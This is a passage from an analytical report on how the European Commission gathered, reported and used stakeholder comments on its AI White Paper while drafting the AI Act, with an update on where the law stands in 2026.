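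Neither EPIC nor the banks wanted the label, though they disagreed about almost everything else. The European Banking Federation argued that customers seeing no label could not tell whether the product had failed the test or the company had never applied. Customers might assume the worst, which would in effect force companies to join the voluntary scheme. EPIC feared that companies would charge more for labelled products, which would disadvantage people with low incomes. SHERPA saw some value in a label as an addition to binding rules, provided it was robust and "not symbolic". The Commission expected the scheme to cost little. The European Banking Federation disputed this because AI is often built into larger systems and is difficult to assess separately, but it gave no figures.

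The European Banking Federation also pointed out that the options did not deal with the supply chain. An employer who buys ranking software cannot know all its features, while the maker may not know how the employer uses it. BSA (2020), which represents software companies, recommended giving responsibility to whichever of the two was better placed to bear it, and compared this to how data protection law divides duties.

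The Commission had left the definition of AI open, asking whether it should be narrow or broad and giving examples ranging from machine learning to automated decision-making. AFME proposed adapting the definition written by the Commission's expert group. The European Banking Federation warned that this definition could cover any automated system, and wanted the law to focus on technology that adapts. But it also thought it unfair to treat a bad system of hand-written rules as harmless and a well-tested machine-learning system as high-risk. A narrow definition would have this effect, since it would exclude software that follows a fixed rule, such as rejecting every applicant without a degree. ALLAI avoided this problem by proposing to define the law's scope by a system's impact on people, whatever technique it uses.

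Science Europe, an association of national research funders and institutes, called the notice "purely business oriented" in *Research is Important for AI … and AI for Research*. It found this surprising, since many respondents had told the Commission in the spring that research mattered to them. Those respondents had mostly been rating public support for research, which was not the subject of the planned law. Science Europe's stronger point was that the law itself could affect research. Researchers develop AI systems and could be liable for them, and funders may use AI to choose reviewers or pre-assess applications, which is similar to ranking job applicants.

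Few of these positions appear to have changed since June. AFME carried over views from its White Paper response, SHERPA reported that it had "reiterated" the need for mandatory rules, and the European Banking Federation presented its comment as a complement to its earlier one. The federation's view differed from the German Banking Industry Committee's call in June for minimum standards even for low-risk AI, but this was a disagreement between two associations rather than a change in either's position. The comments mainly added fallback positions, as opponents of binding rules responded to a list that included them by explaining which version they could accept.

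### The timetable

Orrick reported that the Commission expected to complete the full impact assessment in December 2020, and the Portuguese law firm VdA reported that the proposal would follow in the first quarter of 2021. The December date left the Commission about three months after the comment period closed to study the comments and finish the assessment.

The notice appeared less than six weeks after the public consultation ended. The Commission had the questionnaire statistics by then, but it had not fully analysed the position papers and did not publish its report on them until November. The dates do not show that officials ignored the papers, since they could read them before publishing an analysis and still had months to change the options. The dates also do not show that the papers influenced the list.

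Much of the list predated the consultation. *European Strategy on artificial intelligence* (Gasparotti and Harta, 2020), an assessment for the German think tank cep, reports that a draft of the White Paper leaked in mid-January 2020. According to cep's *European strategy for artificial intelligence* (2020), the draft already contained a voluntary label and mandatory requirements for high-risk AI. Respondents did not invent these two options, though they may have affected how the Commission judged them. The draft's other main option, requirements for public authorities, was not a separate option in July.

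The origin of option 3c, which covered all AI, is less clear. The Commission may have included it because some respondents had opposed limiting new duties to high-risk applications, or because an impact assessment should compare a full range of choices.

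## How the Commission reported and used the results

The Commission released the questionnaire results on 17 July 2020. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Commission welcomes final Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* quotes the internal market commissioner, Thierry Breton, welcoming "more than 1200 contributions" that day and saying they would feed into a balanced framework from which smaller companies could benefit too. In the nine months between releasing the results and proposing the law, the Commission described the contributions several times, and not always in the same way.

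### The summary report and the final report

The July summary report covered only the questions with fixed answers, so it left out the reasons and reservations that respondents gave in text boxes and position papers. On its results page, the European Commission promised an in-depth analysis before it made a proposal.

That analysis, the final report, came out in November 2020 and included the position papers, over 400 of which had come with a questionnaire and over 50 on their own. The papers were most useful on subjects where the questionnaire offered no fixed answers, such as the definition of AI. Each text box drew comments from between 81 and 598 respondents, at most about half of the total. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the April 2021 proposal summarises the free-text material. Stakeholders mostly wanted a narrow, clear and precise definition of AI, and they also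 wanted the law to define terms such as "risk" and "harm".

The Commission did not adopt a narrow definition of AI, although it had reported the request for one. The main sentence of its definition resembled the OECD's, which DIGITALEUROPE had recommended, but an annex extended the definition to hand-written logical rules and ordinary statistical methods.

### One answer in several wordings

A third of respondents ticked the statement that existing law "may have some gaps". In its summary report, the Commission wrote about modifying the law, which the form had not mentioned. Someone who suspects a gap might want official guidance or more research before the law is changed.

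DG CNECT later returned to the form's wording. Scalzo (2021), in *A European strategy on AI*, a set of slides dated 25 March 2021, reported that 33% found that current law "may have some gaps". Four weeks later, the European Commission dropped the "may" in its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), writing that businesses, public authorities, academics and NGOs all agreed that "legislative gaps exist or that new legislation is needed". This combined the 33% with the 42% who had asked for a new law, and presented the possible gaps as fact. The Commission did add that the majority among businesses was smaller.

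The slides also include a note that the figures exclude people who gave no answer, so the 42% is a share of those who answered, not of all 1,215 respondents. They show the result on limiting duties to high-risk applications as 43% to 31%, but include no result on remote biometric identification, where opinion had split most widely. The file still contains comments that two officials wrote in November 2020. Parts of it were therefore at least four months old in March, so its mention of a voluntary label is weak evidence that the Commission still planned one then.

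### How much agreement there was

In the memorandum, the Commission called stakeholders "largely supportive of regulatory intervention". This description is fair if "intervention" includes minor changes to existing law, since only 3% in the consultation found current law fully sufficient. But it does not show that stakeholders disagreed on the main choice, which was whether to limit new duties to high-risk applications.

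The Commission also wrote in the memorandum that most respondents explicitly favoured a risk-based approach over blanket regulation of all AI. This is harder to check, because "risk-based" covers much more than the option the Commission chose. A count of respondents who supported risk-based rules could include the Future of Life Institute, which had recommended the German five-level scheme and opposed the high-risk limit. Only one question asked respondents directly about the high-risk limit, and it did not produce a majority.

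The executive summary reports the division more openly, stating that industry and public authorities agreed with the limit, while citizens and civil society were more likely to disagree. But it gives no figures, and "agree" overstates industry's support, since only just over half of business respondents said yes.

The summary also doesn't include who supported each option, although that is the question in the passage's heading. DG CNECT had revised the July list of options. The label was now Option 1, and a new Option 2 would have regulated AI sector by sector. Option 3 set binding requirements for high-risk AI, and Option 3+ added voluntary codes of conduct for other AI. Option 4 applied the requirements to all AI. The Commission preferred Option 3+. The questionnaire predated this list, so the answers could only suggest how respondents might have ranked the options.

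The introduction to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) states that the White Paper attracted comments from more than 1,250 stakeholders and that the Commission published the inception impact assessment "as a result". This cannot be right for at least part of the inception impact assessment, because two of its options were already in the leaked draft of January 2020.

### What the Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked for

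DG CNECT sent its draft impact assessment to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer, on 18 November 2020. The Board met on 16 December and rejected the draft. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both of the Board's opinions.

The Board's main objections were that the draft did not explain how the law would fit with the planned liability rules, what the options contained, or how heavily the costs would fall on small companies. In the sixth of seven suggested improvements, the Board asked DG CNECT to make better use of the consultation and to reflect the views of different groups, "including SMEs and relevant minority views". It also wanted a more balanced discussion of those views throughout the report. The Board evidently found the draft unbalanced, but it did not say which groups the draft favoured.

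DG CNECT resubmitted the report on 23 February 2021. This time the Board approved it, noted substantial changes, and criticised only the cost estimates. The Board did not comment on stakeholder views again, which suggests that it was satisfied, or at least no longer thought the matter worth raising. The frank sentence about citizens and civil society may date from this revision, but only a comparison with the rejected draft would confirm this. The rejection probably delayed the proposal, which the Commission had planned for the first quarter of 2021 and published on 21 April.

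### From the White Paper to the proposal

The proposal kept much of the White Paper's plan, with large changes on some points.

| Question | White Paper, February 2020 | Proposal, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Duties for high-risk AI; voluntary label for the rest | Duties for high-risk AI; voluntary codes of conduct for the rest; a few transparency duties |
| What is high-risk | A risky use in a listed sector, with exceptions | AI in certain regulated products, and listed uses in eight areas |
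| Remote biometric identification | Special requirements and a public debate | Ban on live police use in public places, with exceptions; otherwise high-risk |
| Conformity assessment | By the maker or an outside body | By the maker for most listed uses; existing checks for products |

**Scope** changed least. The result was close to what most business respondents and the 14 governments had wanted, and far from what Access Now and EPIC had demanded. But the Commission had held this position before anyone responded, so it is unclear from the outcome whether industry helped to defend it or the Commission kept its own plan.

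The Commission replaced the proposed label with codes of conduct, although a bare majority of respondents had found the label useful. Nobody could have predicted this change from the percentages. The 14 governments had asked for self-regulation as well as labels, and both the European Banking Federation and EPIC had opposed a label, so any of them could claim the change as a success.

The Commission's proposal dropped **the two-step sector test**, although the reported result was 59% in its favour. Under the proposal, AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or itself a product, that must already pass an outside check under EU law. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears on a list that covers, among other things, recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. The list therefore covers software that ranks job applicants, which the White Paper had treated as high-risk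 through an exception.

Germany's government had objected to requiring both conditions, as had vzbv (2020), the federation of German consumer organisations, which wanted legal requirements for applications in any sector. Industry bodies such as DIGITALEUROPE and AFME had also disliked the reliance on sectors. Godinho, Flores and Marques of Lusófona University in Porto had warned in *Consultation on The White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* that a system that keeps learning might adapt in ways that take it out of its risk category.

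Critics came from every side, so nobody can credit the change to any one of them. Pressure also came from the heads of government in the European Council, who called in October 2020 for a clear determination of which AI was high-risk, and from the Board, which asked in December for a better-founded definition and list. The critics did not get all they wanted, because the Commission could add new uses to the list only within the eight areas. This kept something like the old list of sectors instead of adopting vzbv's "any sector".

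The proposal moved furthest from the White Paper on **remote biometric identification**. The White Paper had contained no outright bans, but the proposal had four, including one on live identification by the police in publicly accessible places. Police could still use it to look for crime victims and missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious cases. They would normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. The ban did not cover private companies, though their systems would count as high-risk and data protection law would still apply.

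The proposal is closer to the position of the 15% of respondents who would have allowed the technology under conditions than to that of the 28% who wanted a complete ban. It could also satisfy some of those who wanted a halt until the EU legislated. The exception for missing children matches an example DIGITALEUROPE gave, but that example is common in debates about facial recognition, so the match is weak evidence of who suggested the exception.

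The bans as a group look more like the result of civil society's lobbying. Access Now had asked for a ban on general scoring of citizens, and the proposal prohibited such scoring by public authorities. Access Now also wanted predictive policing banned, but the Commission only classed those systems as high-risk. The draft that the Board read already contained four bans, and the Board wanted to know on what basis DG CNECT had selected them. The European Parliament had adopted a resolution with its own draft law on AI ethics in October 2020, and the Commission wrote that its proposal took that resolution into account. Campaigners who lobbied both institutions may have influenced the bans through either one, or not at all.

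The rules on **conformity assessment** were closest to AmCham EU's position. Makers of most systems on the list would check their own compliance. Outside bodies would mainly assess biometric identification systems, and makers could avoid this by fully applying official technical standards. For products such as medical devices, machinery and toys, the existing procedures would also cover the AI requirements. The law would not apply directly to cars and aircraft, so the vehicle rules that DIGITALEUROPE had praised would stay in place.

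Slightly more respondents had chosen external assessment than self-assessment. The Commission could still say that it had followed the most popular answer, the combined option, because that option did not specify who would do the checking. Belfield and colleagues, who wanted independent testing centres, did not persuade the Commission on this point.

Lobbying is one possible explanation for the Commission's choice of self-assessment. Another is that EU product law already lets manufacturers assess many goods themselves, which gave officials a model to follow. The Commission's stated reason was that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate, and the Centre for the Governance of AI had made a similar point about testing. Cost may also have mattered. The draft put verification at €3,000 to €7,500 per application, but the Board could not find the source of that figure.

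### Lake's comparison with the adopted law

In a thesis, Lake studied influence statistically by comparing the position papers with the AI Act as adopted in 2024. Lake kept 326 of the 440 papers and excluded the rest because they were too short or not in English. The excluded papers included one in German from the Austrian trade union federation.

A program then searched every sentence for set terms, such as "fundamental rights" or "certification", and assigned matching sentences to themes. Explicit demands counted for more. A clustering method sorted the papers into six groups according to the themes they stressed. The largest group focused on technical governance, meaning standards, certification and risk assessment. Four others focused on rights, innovation, the burden on industry and medical safety, and one had no dominant theme. Different types of organisation appeared in the same group.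 In the rights group, for example, NGOs wrote 43.5% of the papers and businesses wrote about 14.5%.

Lake ran the same search on the White Paper and on the AI Act and measured how closely each group's profile matched the two texts. Every group matched the Act less closely than the White Paper. The drop was smallest for the technical governance group, larger for the rights group, and largest for the innovation and industry groups. Lake concludes that demands make it into law if drafters can turn them into enforceable duties, regardless of which group makes them. A call for human oversight, for example, is much easier to legislate than a call for AI to serve society, because it can become an article with someone responsible for it.

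The explanation is plausible, and the poor result for industry gives some reason to doubt that the best-funded lobby simply won. But the measure is crude, because it records which subjects a paper raised and not which side it took. A company that opposed outside certification and an NGO that demanded it would both score on "certification", and so would the Act, whatever it required.

The word list also counts "regulation" as a marker of the governance theme, and the AI Act, as an EU regulation, uses the phrase "this Regulation" throughout. Unless the cleaning of the text removed those phrases, some of the rise in governance language, by far the largest change Lake found, is only due to the Act being a regulation. The thesis is also inconsistent about how much text the program classified, giving about 9% of sentences in one place and roughly half of a typical paper in an appendix.

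Lake states that matching themes do not prove influence, and that the study did not observe the drafting or the negotiations. The study also compares 2020 directly with 2024, leaving out the proposal of April 2021, so it cannot separate the Commission's use of the consultation from later changes by Parliament and the governments.

### Where these points stand in late 2026

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and keeps the proposal's basic design, but the high-risk duties do not yet apply. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 to postpone them (Council of the European Union, *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading*, 2026), and the Council's approval was reported on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment, dated 8 July (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Regulation (EU)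 2026/1744*, 2026), entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will now apply to the listed uses, including recruitment, from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The list of banned practices has grown to nine (European Commission, *AI Act* overview) and includes some forms of crime prediction that the 2021 proposal would have allowed. On liability, the majority wanted the Product Liability Directive revised, and in 2024 the EU adopted a new directive that treats software as a product and makes it easier for victims to prove a defect. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to ease claims based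 on fault, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.
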